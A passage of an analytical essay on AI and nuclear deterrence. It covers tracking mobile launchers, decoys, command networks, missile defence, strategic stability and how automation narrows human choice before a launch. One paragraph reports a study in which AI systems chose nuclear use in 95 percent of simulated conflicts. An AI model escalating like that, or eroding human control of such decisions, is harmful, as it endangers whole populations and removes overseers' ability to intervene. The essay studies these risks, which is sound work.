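He also argues that combining the data can take too much computation. If 20 similar lorries enter a tunnel and 20 come out later, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match those that went in with those that came out. Software can find the best match between two lists like these without trying every possibility. With three or more lists, such as sightings from a camera, a radar and a radio receiver, no known method can find the best match quickly in every case.

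Lin thinks this problem may be less serious in practice. The mathematics concerns the worst possible case, and real battlefields may be easier. Software can also look for a nearly optimal solution, which often takes far less computation. That might be enough for a conventional campaign, but it is less reassuring for an attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear opponent. A solution that correctly locates 90 of 100 launchers could be close to the best possible and still leave ten able to retaliate.

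The argument about unreliable data is more persuasive for missile launchers. Even a perfect calculation gives the wrong answer if it starts with a decoy that every sensor identifies as real. Geist also thinks AI would be most useful to the country under threat, which knows its own forces best and can test its countermeasures on them. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of the book, describes the "fog-of-war machines" that Geist imagines, which would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception.

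Lin finds it absurd to assume that a country would let its forces become vulnerable without responding. Missile builders responded to missile defences by adding multiple warheads and decoys, and bomber crews responded to radar by flying lower and using jammers. Lin's criticism is fair when applied to forecasts in which only the attacker improves. But although the hiding country knows more about its launchers, the searching country knows more about its sensors and can keep that knowledge secret. The American effort to track Soviet SS-25 missiles depended partly on such secrecy.

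Other writers expect AI to favour the attacker. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who suggest that a rival developing superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Their scenario depends on future systems, so the performance of today's image classifiers can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

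### Fooling several sensors at once

Deception becomes much harder when an attacker compares readings from different kinds of sensors. A plywood launcher might look real in a photograph, but it would not reflect radar like metal or give off heat like an engine.

Suppose each of the 400 decoys in the earlier example has a 70 percent chance of fooling a given sensor, and the attacker uses three independent sensors. Only 34 percent of the decoys, about 137, would fool all three. If the sensors never missed a real launcher, an attack with 200 warheads would leave about 24 launchers instead of 64. If the decoys fooled each sensor 95 percent of the time, about 59 launchers would survive. AI could therefore help more by making a decoy's appearance, heat, movement and radio traffic consistent than by perfecting any one of them.

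The comparison also has a drawback for the attacker. If the attacker fires only at objects that all three sensors identify as launchers, a real launcher can escape by hiding from just one sensor. Suppose each sensor identifies a real launcher 90 percent of the time. Only 73 out of 100 launchers would be identified by all three, and about 38 of the 100 would survive the attack even with the weaker decoys. The attacker could instead target any object that at least two sensors identify as a launcher. This would put 97 percent of the real launchers on the target list, but also 78 percent of the weaker decoys.

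The advantage could also shift from one side to the other as technology develops. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) model a similar contest over secret nuclear weapons programmes. Their index is a score for the proliferator's ability to hide a programme, which starts at 20, minus a score for the world's ability to detect it, which starts at 50. The index therefore begins at minus 30, which favours detection. Tools for hiding then improve along a smooth curve driven by commercial AI, while detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. As both improve, it becomes harder to tell which side is ahead.

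Allison and Herzog chose the starting scores themselves and do not offer the model as a forecast. The model also applies only loosely to launchers, because commercial satellites and image software are improving detection too. The uncertainty still matters, because a country that relies on hiding has to stay ahead all the time, while an attacker needs to be ahead, and know it, only once.

### Getting the order through

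A launch order needs only one working route, so it is much more likely to get through if there are several independent routes. If each of three such routes has a 60 percent chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survives is about 94 percent.

Damage can break every route but leave parts of several intact. Hays suggests that AI could detect disruption, send messages around it and restore the network faster than human operators could. For example, it might connect a surviving ground station to an aircraft that can still reach a submarine. If this worked as a fourth route with the same chance of surviving as the other three, the chance that at least one route survives would rise to about 97 percent.

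The improvement would disappear if the software could block every route when it failed. With a 5 percent chance of such a failure, the total would fall to about 93 percent, slightly lower than without the software. A safer design would let operators send orders over the original routes with the software switched off.

AI can help more when a communications network has more links. The United States has traditionally relied on a few large satellites to communicate with its nuclear forces after an attack. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a network like SpaceX's Starlink could back them up or replace them. With 30,000 satellites, about two dozen would be high above the horizon anywhere on Earth, and lasers between the satellites could carry messages around gaps. An enemy would have to destroy many satellites to cut communications, and the owner could launch replacements. Most of this resilience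 would come from the number of satellites, but software would have to keep finding routes for messages as satellites moved or failed.

A cyberattack might disable many links without destroying any. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled modems that connected to a commercial satellite network, but Ukrainian forces kept fighting. Fetter and Sankaran think that sophisticated attacks of this kind may work only once, when nobody expects them, but a single success could still do serious harm if it came during a nuclear attack.

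Unauthorised messages are another danger. In the 1990s, the Pentagon found an electronic back door through which outsiders could have sent launch orders to its missile submarines. According to Hays, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, is developing software agents that can defend important networks on their own. Such software might notice a strange message or an infected computer within seconds.

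A defensive agent could also mistakenly block a genuine launch order because it looks unusual. Real launch orders would be extremely rare, so the software would have to learn mostly from exercises. An opponent might cause this mistake deliberately by making genuine traffic look suspicious. On nuclear networks, it would be safer to let the agent isolate ordinary computers automatically but require a person to approve any action that could stop an order.

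### Keeping missiles working

A missile that fails to launch is as useless as one the enemy destroyed. In the original example, raising reliability from 90 to 95 percent would add about two delivered warheads to the 36 in the second row. Maintenance software is meant to raise reliability by learning which changes in temperature, vibration or electrical current come before a fault, so crews can replace the part in time.

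Lorry engines, pumps and generators run often enough to produce many examples of failure. Missiles rarely fly and nuclear warheads are no longer exploded in tests, so there are far fewer examples of the failures that matter most. The software would therefore probably be better at keeping launchers on the road than at predicting whether a missile would fail in flight.

The Federation of American Scientists' workshop rated maintenance the safest use of AI, but McDonnell and colleagues say the effect of such AI on nuclear risk depends on who uses it and why. Both judgments are reasonable, because maintenance software is unlikely to cause a false alarm but keeps missiles reliable for a first strike as well as for retaliation.

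### Getting past missile defences

Discrimination software, which tells warheads from decoys, could weaken a country's retaliation if an opponent used it for missile defence. Most American defences against long-range missiles try to hit warheads in space. Space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, calls the problem of telling them apart unsolved despite decades of work.

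Suppose a country retaliates with 20 warheads and 180 decoys. The defender has 40 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If the defender cannot tell warheads from decoys, it destroys about three warheads and 17 get through. If software rejects 90 percent of the decoys without rejecting any warheads, the defender can fire at everything that remains, and only about four warheads get through.

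Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI to pick out missiles in cluttered surroundings, but there seem to be no public results from realistic tests against an enemy's decoys. The software would have to recognise decoys that the enemy had probably kept secret.

Even accidental decoys can disrupt missile defence. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Fetter and Sankaran report that engineers needed 11 software changes to deal with it. A defender would not have time to make such changes during a nuclear attack.

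The defender could destroy missiles before they release their decoys. Golden Dome, the US missile defence plan, includes interceptors in orbit for this purpose. They would have to hit the missiles during the few minutes while the engines burn, and Wright notes that engineers could design missiles that burn for less than a minute. An opponent could also launch many missiles at once, mix in cheap rockets without warheads, or shoot down some of the interceptors first.

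Hypersonic gliders can also evade America's main long-range interceptors, which cannot hit anything below about 100 kilometres. The gliders detach from a rocket and glide to their targets at altitudes of 40 to 50 kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran think this makes them good for deterrence, because it gives Russia and China more confidence that they could retaliate. AI that steers a weapon around defences could also help, but a country with good decoys or gliders may not need it.

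### Why survivability makes waiting safer

The case for launching on warning depends on how many weapons a country would lose by waiting. In the example, firing all 100 missiles before the attack landed would deliver about 65 warheads. Waiting would deliver 12 if the enemy had found 90 percent of the launchers, but 41 if it had wasted most of its warheads on decoys. If leaders believe 30 warheads are enough to deter an attack, good decoys remove the need to launch early.

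Leaders who wait also learn whether the alarm was false. Hays suggests that if warheads do arrive, AI could combine satellite, radar and other data to estimate which of the country's own forces survived. Leaders could then choose a response with some idea of what had happened and what they had left.

Missile warning cannot always provide that much time. Fetter and Sankaran compare two attacks on Minot, an American missile base, launched from a Russian one. A president would have about 14 minutes after radar confirmation to order a launch if the missiles carried ordinary warheads, but about two if they carried gliders, which fly too low for radar to detect early. Russia would need hundreds of gliders to threaten most of America's 400 missile silos, but the comparison shows why a force that can wait is safer than one that depends on faster warning.

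AI would do less to help leaders wait before firing in the United States, where submarines on patrol already provide a secure second strike and software cannot hide missile silos. It could help more in a country that relies on mobile launchers. Even there, better decoys would not be enough if an attack could cut leaders off from every surviving launch crew, because leaders would still have a reason to fire while their communications worked.

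Horowitz (2026) argues, as an early judgment, that states with more confidence in their second strike appear less likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. This fits an earlier argument by Horowitz and colleagues that countries worried about their ability to retaliate will be more willing to accept risky automation.

A country's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive an attack is hard to justify when it depends on hiding them. The country can test its decoys against its own sensors, and perhaps against commercial ones, but not against every capability an opponent has kept secret. Its leaders may not learn that the hiding has failed until an attack arrives.

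## Do these gains strengthen deterrence or weaken it?

AI that protects one country's nuclear forces can threaten another's, and a frightened rival may react in ways that make both countries less safe. Strategists discuss this as a problem of strategic stability. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the term for a balance in which no country feels pushed into starting or escalating a war, so that war comes only if someone deliberately chooses it. He thinks it is too early to judge from evidence how AI affects that balance. The debate therefore relies on arguments, calculations and how states reacted to earlier technologies that alarmed them.

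*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of stability. First-strike stability means that no state can launch a surprise attack without fearing devastating retaliation. Crisis stability means that leaders can get through a confrontation without unintentionally starting a war. Arms race stability means that no side has a military advantage it could exploit. These aims conflict. A threat of massive, automatic retaliation is ideal for deterring a surprise attack but very dangerous in a crisis, when forces are moving and leaders are under pressure. AI could likewise improve one kind of stability while damaging another.

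### The case that AI strengthens deterrence

Scharre and Depp argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI, properly used, could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. *The Unavoidable Technology* (The Washington Quarterly, 2021) also argued that AI can strengthen nuclear stability.

Geist and Lohn think more reliable warning could make a false alarm less likely to start a war when a country plans to launch on warning. Better decoys and communications would also help by making it safer to wait.

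Geist and Lohn also describe how better intelligence might lead to smaller arsenals. The United States built much of its Cold War arsenal to convince European allies that it would defend them. Denis Healey, a British defence minister, joked that deterring the Russians took only 5 percent credibility, while reassuring the Europeans took 95. If allies could see for themselves that nobody was preparing an attack, they might need less reassurance. The United States could then keep fewer weapons, which would make its rivals less afraid.

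These gains would strengthen deterrence only if the rivals had similar intelligence, peaceful intentions and good reason to trust their systems. Those conditions are hard to meet. A country with worse intelligence would probably feel exposed, and an aggressive one might take more risks if it thought it could predict its opponent's response.

### Would AI make limited strikes more credible?

Some supporters want AI to help plan limited nuclear strikes. As with low-yield weapons, the aim is a threat that an opponent will believe. Keay and Peters (2025), in *Learning to Love the Bomb?*, argue that planning for a limited nuclear war makes the threat of a smaller response more credible. The idea has gained influence, and the Arms Control Association (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to revise its nuclear guidance to give tactical weapons and limited options a larger role.

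In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposes AI models of Chinese decision-making that would estimate how China might respond to an American attack. In his example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input, and people would make the decision.

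Thinking systematically about an opponent's response is sensible, but the percentages would be very hard to trust. Researchers would need hundreds of comparable cases to check whether events given a 2 percent chance happen about 2 percent of the time, and there has never been a nuclear exchange. Keay and Peters say that conclusions about limited nuclear war are provisional for this reason. Peters also cites a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated conflicts. Real leaders have never used such weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent, so a model with that tendency could predict their decisions poorly.

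Peters concludes that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts an adversary's response better than people can. That is reasonable, but nobody can currently show that it does. A president who believed the example's figures would be accepting a 12 percent chance of nuclear retaliation to destroy one naval base. If the AI's estimate were wrongly lower, the president might accept that risk without knowing it.

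### How sure could an attacker be?

The case against these gains begins with the possibility of a disarming strike. If an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, it has about an 8 percent chance (0.95^50) of destroying them all, by the same calculation used earlier for 20 launchers. The last column of the table uses the assumption from the earlier retaliation example that each surviving launcher has about a 65 percent chance of delivering its warhead.

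| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one warhead gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 | 96% |
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 | 81% |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 | 28% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 | 3% |

An attacker that wanted a 90 percent chance of destroying every launcher would need about a 99.8 percent chance against each one.

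In the 99 percent row, the attacker would have more than a one in four chance of suffering a nuclear explosion, which should deter almost any leader. But the threatened country would have a 61 percent chance of losing every launcher, and it couldn't be sure that the attacker's leaders would be cautious. The capability could therefore cause panic even if it were too unreliable to use.

The independence assumption also matters a great deal. Suppose the attacker can find the launchers only by reading their crews' coded messages, and has a 95 percent chance of being able to read them. If it can, it destroys all 50 launchers, and if it can't, it destroys none. Each launcher still has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of losing all of them is now 95 percent, compared with 8 percent if the launchers' fates were independent. Leaders can therefore reasonably worry about a single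 hidden weakness in their force.

### Why modest gains can alarm a rival

In May and June 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. One group of participants, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target its opponent's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included an expert on AI-generated fakes, thought that countries would be able to fool such a system.

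Geist and Lohn, who wrote up the workshops, argue that tracking could be dangerous whichever group was right. They think even a modest improvement in combining data about missile locations could make a rival feel much less secure, and that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that works. They don't explain why, but a country that knew its launchers were exposed could replace them, while one that only suspected it might keep relying on them and panic in a crisis. This is expert judgment, since nobody can run an experiment on how leaders would react.

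A country can't observe how many of its launchers an opponent would destroy. It has to guess from the opponent's satellites, exercises and budgets, and if it guesses too low, it could lose the whole force. Suppose the attacker has a 70 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, but the threatened country believes the figure is 95 percent. On average 15 launchers would survive, but the country's leaders would plan as if only two or three would.

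The attacker can make the opposite mistake and overrate its own system. Horowitz points out that people often overrate a new technology early on and may later underrate it, after it has improved. The early period is the most worrying, because one side might attack with a system that fails while the other takes drastic measures to escape a threat that hardly exists. Participants in the RAND workshops agreed that the risk would be highest just after AI made a new capability possible.

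Geist and Lohn note that a state could win concessions in a crisis if its opponent feared it could launch a disarming strike. That gives governments a reason to encourage the fear, or at least not to dispel it, even though doing so makes the crisis more dangerous.

### What a frightened country might do

The quickest response would be to send launchers out of their garrisons early in a crisis. That makes them harder to destroy, but it can look like preparation for an attack and tempt the opponent to strike before the launchers scatter.

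The country could also build more weapons. If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rose from 95 to 99 percent, the average number of survivors among 50 launchers would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. The country would need 250 launchers to restore the average to 2.5. The necessary increase could be smaller, because a larger force would be harder to track and take more weapons to destroy. But the attacker might see even a smaller build-up as a threat and respond with one of its own.

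Launching on warning would be faster and cheaper for a country that already had warning sensors, but it would expose the country to more false alarms. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who criticised counterforce in the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (2018), gives an example from 1995, when Russia's warning system mistook a scientific rocket launched from an island off Norway for a missile from an American submarine. A missile from that area could reach Moscow in about 10 minutes. A government could also let local commanders or machines order retaliation, which would create its own dangers.

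Geist and Lohn's calculations suggest that some preparations for a disarming strike would be visible. Covering the area where one launcher might be would take three large submarine-launched warheads with a 10-minute flight, or five smaller ones, so attacking 50 launchers would take 150 or 250. Accurate cruise missiles fired from close by could need only one or two warheads per launcher. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to move weapons close to its opponent's launchers, where the opponent may notice them.

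Once the weapons were in place, the chance to attack might last only minutes. The attacker would feel pressure to take it, and the opponent would feel pressure to fire its missiles before losing them. Either side could then start a war that neither wanted.

### Are nuclear arsenals really becoming more vulnerable?

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) conclude that countries are losing the ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons, and that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. In their Belfer Center policy brief, they argue that disarmament treaties could make a first strike easier, because the treaties reduce the number of nuclear targets while conventional weapons, cyberattacks and missile defences keep improving.

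They accept that better counterforce could start arms races, but they think such races are "nearly inevitable". The United States will build better sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway, and those weapons will also threaten nuclear forces, so in their view holding back would bring little benefit. Counterforce might also discourage a rival from starting a conventional war, stop it from using nuclear weapons if it was losing, and protect American cities if deterrence failed.

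Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied in a 2018 letter to *Physics and Society*. They agreed that accurate missiles had made silos more vulnerable but thought this had limited strategic importance, because only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos and governments had known about the weakness for decades. China has since built several hundred silos, so their vulnerability matters more now than it did then.

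Carr and MacDonald thought the argument about sensors was much weaker because Lieber and Press had listed improvements that help countries search for weapons without comparing them with improvements that help countries hide them. Bracken similarly describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve in response to each other. Another correspondent, Alvin Saperstein, objected that Lieber and Press had shown no serious threat to submarines.

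Lieber and Press answered that many countries keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and control them from hardened command posts, so accuracy matters well beyond silos. They pointed out that the United States had trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. They agreed that countermeasures could work but thought rich countries could more easily afford them.

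Lieber and Press's case that nuclear arsenals are becoming less survivable is strongest for small or poor nuclear states. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts that survivability is declining but thinks their article may exaggerate how exposed submarines and mobile launchers are. Because of secrecy, Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War evidence about submarines, and they concede in a footnote that their analysis of North Korea's roads does not apply directly to Russia or China.

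Ludvik also finds that several stronger countries have considered destroying a small rival's nuclear weapons, but none of those crises ended in a disarming strike. He attributes this to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. This is reassuring, though there have been few such crises, and none took place with today's sensors.

The weakest part of Lieber and Press's argument is the step from prediction to policy. American conventional forces will probably alarm rivals whatever the United States does, but adding weapons specifically for destroying nuclear forces could alarm them further.

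### Attacks before launch

Military writers call attempts to stop a missile before it takes off "left of launch", because they fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. An attacker could bomb the launcher, jam its communications or sabotage its software. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that such non-nuclear attacks could paralyse retaliation and so give countries a reason to strike first. AI might help an attacker find flaws in software or choose which communication links to attack. NTI (2025) adds that AI could help an attacker target the people responsible for nuclear security.

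A cyberattack could make a disarming strike more likely to succeed because missiles that use the same software may share the same flaw. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers. Adding a cyberattack with a 50 percent chance of disabling all their missiles would raise the chance that none can retaliate from about 8 percent to about 54 percent. But the attacker could not safely test the cyberattack on the real missiles, so it would have little idea whether the cyberattack would work.

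Secrecy makes such attacks particularly bad for stability. A hidden flaw in an opponent's launch system can't deter the way a submarine can, because the opponent would fix the flaw if it found out. A country that suspects sabotage has no good way to rule it out, and in a crisis its leaders may want to fire their missiles while they still can.

Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accurate weapons and better sensors have also made nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in particular less able to survive an attack. In a conventional war, an attack on a communications site meant to disrupt ordinary forces could look like the start of a disarming strike if nuclear forces used the same site.

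### How the danger differs between countries

Because of its submarines, the United States has the least to fear and, by Horowitz's argument, is in the best position to be careful with AI. But other nuclear states worry most about American sensors and precision weapons. Lieber and Press warn that the next American submarines will have to evade whatever sensors Russia and China develop over 30 to 40 years.

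Russia has a large and varied arsenal that no public evidence suggests anyone could destroy in one strike, but its leaders have still worried that someone might. Geist and Lohn report that in about 2000 Russia expected mobile missiles to keep its forces safe, but that fear of American tracking later seemed to push it back towards large silo missiles that it might have to launch during an attack. Russia was also developing a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could cross an ocean and destroy a coastal city after the Kremlin had been hit. Russia probably meant it as a last resort for retaliation, although Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon. American missile defences also worried Russia, so these decisions don't show how much the fear of tracking mattered on its own.

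China has had more reason for concern, and its nuclear build-up may partly be a response. Von Hippel wrote in 2018 that China could not launch on warning because it had no early-warning system. It has since put warning satellites into orbit, so it may now be able to launch on warning. More launchers and better warning would make China's retaliation more certain, but would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

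North Korea is the most exposed. Mark Bell, a political scientist who also wrote in *Physics and Society*, thinks an American military operation would probably begin by attacking North Korea's command system, which would give North Korea's leaders a strong reason to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. Lieber and Press see the same weakness as a reason for better counterforce, which could save many lives if North Korea had already begun a nuclear war. Both arguments can be right, because the ability to limit damage in a nuclear war may also make one more likely.

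For India and Pakistan, the main difference is distance. An attacker in the RAND calculations needed weapons close to the launchers, and much of Pakistan lies within a few hundred kilometres of India. Bell says Pakistan threatens limited nuclear use to deter an Indian attack. If Pakistan believed India could find its launchers, it might feel pressure to use them early in a conventional war. War on the Rocks (2022) also suggests that for some rivals, including India and Pakistan, AI might strengthen second strikes and reduce the fear of losing leaders and command systems. There is little public evidence of what either country has done with AI in its nuclear forces.

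A tracking system aimed at one country can alarm others. The United States might improve its tracking to deal with North Korea, but Geist and Lohn report that Russia and China fear the same technology could eventually threaten them. If China responded by expanding its forces, India might feel less secure and expand its own, and Pakistan might then react to India.

### Can a country adopt only the protective uses?

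Some uses of AI are fairly easy to keep separate from a disarming strike. Neither decoys nor software that reroutes launch orders around damaged links helps a country find an opponent's launchers. But even these could make a first strike more attractive if they convinced a leader that the opponent's retaliation would fail.

Software that searches for launchers is much harder to limit to defensive use. A country can use it to check whether satellites could detect its own launchers, then train it on images of an opponent's. Missile warning raises a similar problem because the same tracking data can guide missile defences, which weaken an opponent's ability to retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that leaders should examine the nuclear risks of conventional military sensors, networks and tools such as Project Maven, as well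 as AI inside NC3.

A rival would also struggle to check how a country was using its software. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles from the air. The article is about superintelligence, but a new targeting model built on simpler AI also leaves no such physical evidence. Even if inspectors examined one version of the software, its owner could retrain it the next day.

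The equipment used with the software is easier to monitor than the software itself. Participants in the RAND workshops suggested controlling the vehicles and satellites that carry sensors. Geist and Lohn propose verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers. Such an agreement would lengthen the flight to the target, giving launchers more time to move and leaders less reason to fear an attack within minutes, though it would not prevent anyone from improving image recognition.

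Such an agreement would be hardest to apply where it might help most. India and Pakistan cannot move farther apart, and the United States keeps aircraft and missiles near North Korea and China to defend its allies. A country that uses decoys and hidden routes wants its opponent to believe that its launchers would survive, but explaining how would help the opponent find them.

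## Where does decision support end and automation begin?

Decision support gives people information, assessments or options and leaves the choice to them, while automation carries out a step without a person choosing it each time. One system can do both. Missile-warning computers already subtract the background from every satellite image automatically, and the result helps a crew decide what to report. A president can keep sole authority over nuclear weapons even if software settles most of the questions that lead up to the order. It is hard to tell when so many earlier steps have been automated that the person making the final choice has little left to decide.

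### From a signal to a launch

The table follows a possible attack through seven steps, assuming that a machine performs each one.

| Machine's step | What a person still chooses | What designers or software have already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a signal | Whether to look more closely | How strong a signal must be before anyone sees it |
| Classify it | Whether to accept the label | Which labels exist and which examples define them |
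| Declare an attack likely | Whether to tell leaders, and how confidently | Which evidence counts, and how likely an attack was beforehand |
| Rank targets | Which targets to keep, drop or move | What makes a target important, and which objects never reach the list |
| Recommend a response | Whether to accept it, ask for another or wait | The goals, the forecast of the enemy's reaction and the options on offer |
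| Prepare the response | Whether to send the order | The weapons, routes and timing |
| Carry it out | Whether to intervene, if there is still time | Everything else |

Launch is the last step, and each earlier step limits the one after it. A crew can dismiss a heat source that the software has flagged, but it can't question a faint plume that fell below the software's threshold for flagging. Preparing a response can also change the situation before anyone approves that response. For example, the opponent may react if software sends launchers out of garrison.

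Declaring an attack likely is the first step that needs a judgment about the enemy's intentions. The Soviet Union tried to automate part of that judgment with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts that the Soviets gave it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. VRYAN could not launch anything, but its biased output contributed to a scare in 1983 in which the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

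### What the usual labels leave open

A human in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop supervises a system that acts unless that person stops it. These definitions don't cover whether the person has the time or knowledge to overrule the system. An officer in the loop who has to approve 500 targets an hour has about seven seconds for each, and so has far less control than a supervisor on the loop with ten minutes to stop a single strike.

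The idea of "meaningful human control" is an attempt to deal with this problem. The phrase is common in debates about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It has no agreed definition, but it generally means that a person must understand what the system is doing and be able to change the outcome.

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), summarises a fuller list of requirements from a 2024 United Nations report. Operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law. They must be able to use their judgment, change the objectives, and interrupt or switch off the system. They must also be able to limit its tasks and targets, and how long, how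 widely and on what scale it operates.

States have not adopted such a list for nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that people should control nuclear decisions, but little clarity about which actions they should control. Even for conventional weapons, governments disagree about the basic terms. The United States prefers the term "human judgment", Britain says the right level of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and Russia rejects any discussion of "meaningful" control. The American preference has a practical basis, since nobody can control most missiles continuously from launch to impact.

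The United States sets a higher standard for nuclear weapons. In 2022 it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision. Depending on how broadly it is read, "informing" could cover every step from the first flagged signal onward or only the briefing the president receives.

### One system, three settings

The same software can support a decision or automate it, depending on how its owner sets it up. In 2026, DIU asked companies to propose a system for tracking space and missile threats, which must support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". By the usual meanings of these terms, in the first mode an analyst would approve each alert, in the second alerts would go out unless a supervisor stopped them, and in the third they would go straight to the next system. DIU also wants fast machine-to-machine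 connections that can drive automated command and control.

The same algorithm, with the same accuracy, could run in all three modes. Only a setting would differ, and a commander might change it under pressure. Suppose the system produces 300 alerts an hour in a crisis and an analyst needs a minute to check each one. Keeping an analyst in the loop for every alert would take five analysts working without a break. With only two on duty, 180 alerts an hour would go unchecked, and the commander would have a strong reason to choose a mode that didn't wait for an analyst.

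Design still matters, because a system with no link to the command network can't pass an alert to it in any mode. But someone who knows only which system the Pentagon bought can't tell how much human approval its use involves. Even the most cautious mode might offer less control than it appears to, because DIU wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", and an analyst may have no independent way to check such a pattern before approving it. The request covers threat information, not nuclear launches, so none of the three modes would let the software fire a nuclear weapon.

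### Five tests of a real choice

Five practical questions are a better guide than the labels to how much a person decides. The table applies these questions to three possible AI outputs.

| Question | Launch alert | Target list | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person check it from another source? | Yes, once radar can detect the missiles | Partly, because listed targets are easier to check than missing ones | No sensor can confirm it, but separate staff could prepare their own |
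| Is there time to do so? | A few minutes | Weeks in peacetime, minutes for a moving launcher | Perhaps seven minutes after a warning, longer in a slower crisis |
| What happens if the person does nothing? | The alert stops there or goes to leaders automatically | The old list stays or the new one takes effect | Nothing, unless the system acts by default |
| Can the person see what the system left out? | Only if it shows rejected tracks and other explanations | Only if it shows rejected objects and the reasons | Only if it shows the discarded options, including waiting |
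| Can the person refuse without penalty? | Not always, as Petrov's reprimand shows | Possibly not, if a dropped target turns out to be real | Legally yes, but a president may fear the blame |

Launch alerts do best on the first question because radar offers an independent physical check, but Blair's timeline shows that this check comes late. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that the pace of AI could turn operators into "mere observers". A crew that receives new alerts faster than it can check the old ones would be close to that.

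The default when a person does nothing can matter more than who has formal authority. If an alert goes no further until an officer forwards it, hesitation delays a real warning, which risks breaking the "always" half of the always/never rule. If the alert goes to leaders unless the officer cancels it within 30 seconds, hesitation lets a false alarm through, which puts more strain on the "never" half.

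Target lists are hard to check because they are long. At one minute per target, checking 200 would take three hours and 20 minutes, and any mobile launchers on the list could be far away by then. An analyst could check a random 20 instead. If a tenth of the list were wrong, the sample would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one error. An analyst who found one would know that the list was unreliable, but not which of the other 180 targets were wrong.

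The penalty for overruling the software can be informal. An officer who removes a target that turns out to be a real launcher has made a visible mistake, while one who accepts the whole list can blame the software. The same list can pass the tests in one situation and fail them in another. Planners who revise it over several weeks can check the sources, compare alternatives and argue about priorities. If software reorders the list during an attack, they may be able to do little more than approve it.

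### Why recommending is different from detecting

An alert is a claim that missiles are in flight, and engineers can use test launches to measure how often a detector is right. A recommendation also depends on what a leader values, such as how many deaths would be acceptable to destroy a missile base. Even afterwards, nobody can be sure the recommended option was the best one, because nobody sees what would have happened under the others.

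Suppose a warning has a 90 percent chance of being real. Software designed to save as many missiles as possible from destruction would recommend launching them immediately. Software designed to avoid starting a nuclear war by mistake would recommend waiting, because a launch would have a 10 percent chance of starting one. Both programs could have the same data and calculate the probability correctly, but their recommendations would differ because they were designed for different goals. A president who saw only the recommendation might not know what those goals were.

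AI can also influence a recommendation without being part of the nuclear system. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns in his article for the Arms Control Association that leaders may not know AI has shaped their view of a crisis. For example, a language model might summarise intelligence for officers planning a conventional operation, and nuclear planners might later rely on that summary. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments used to help develop nuclear options.

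### Language models in simulated crises

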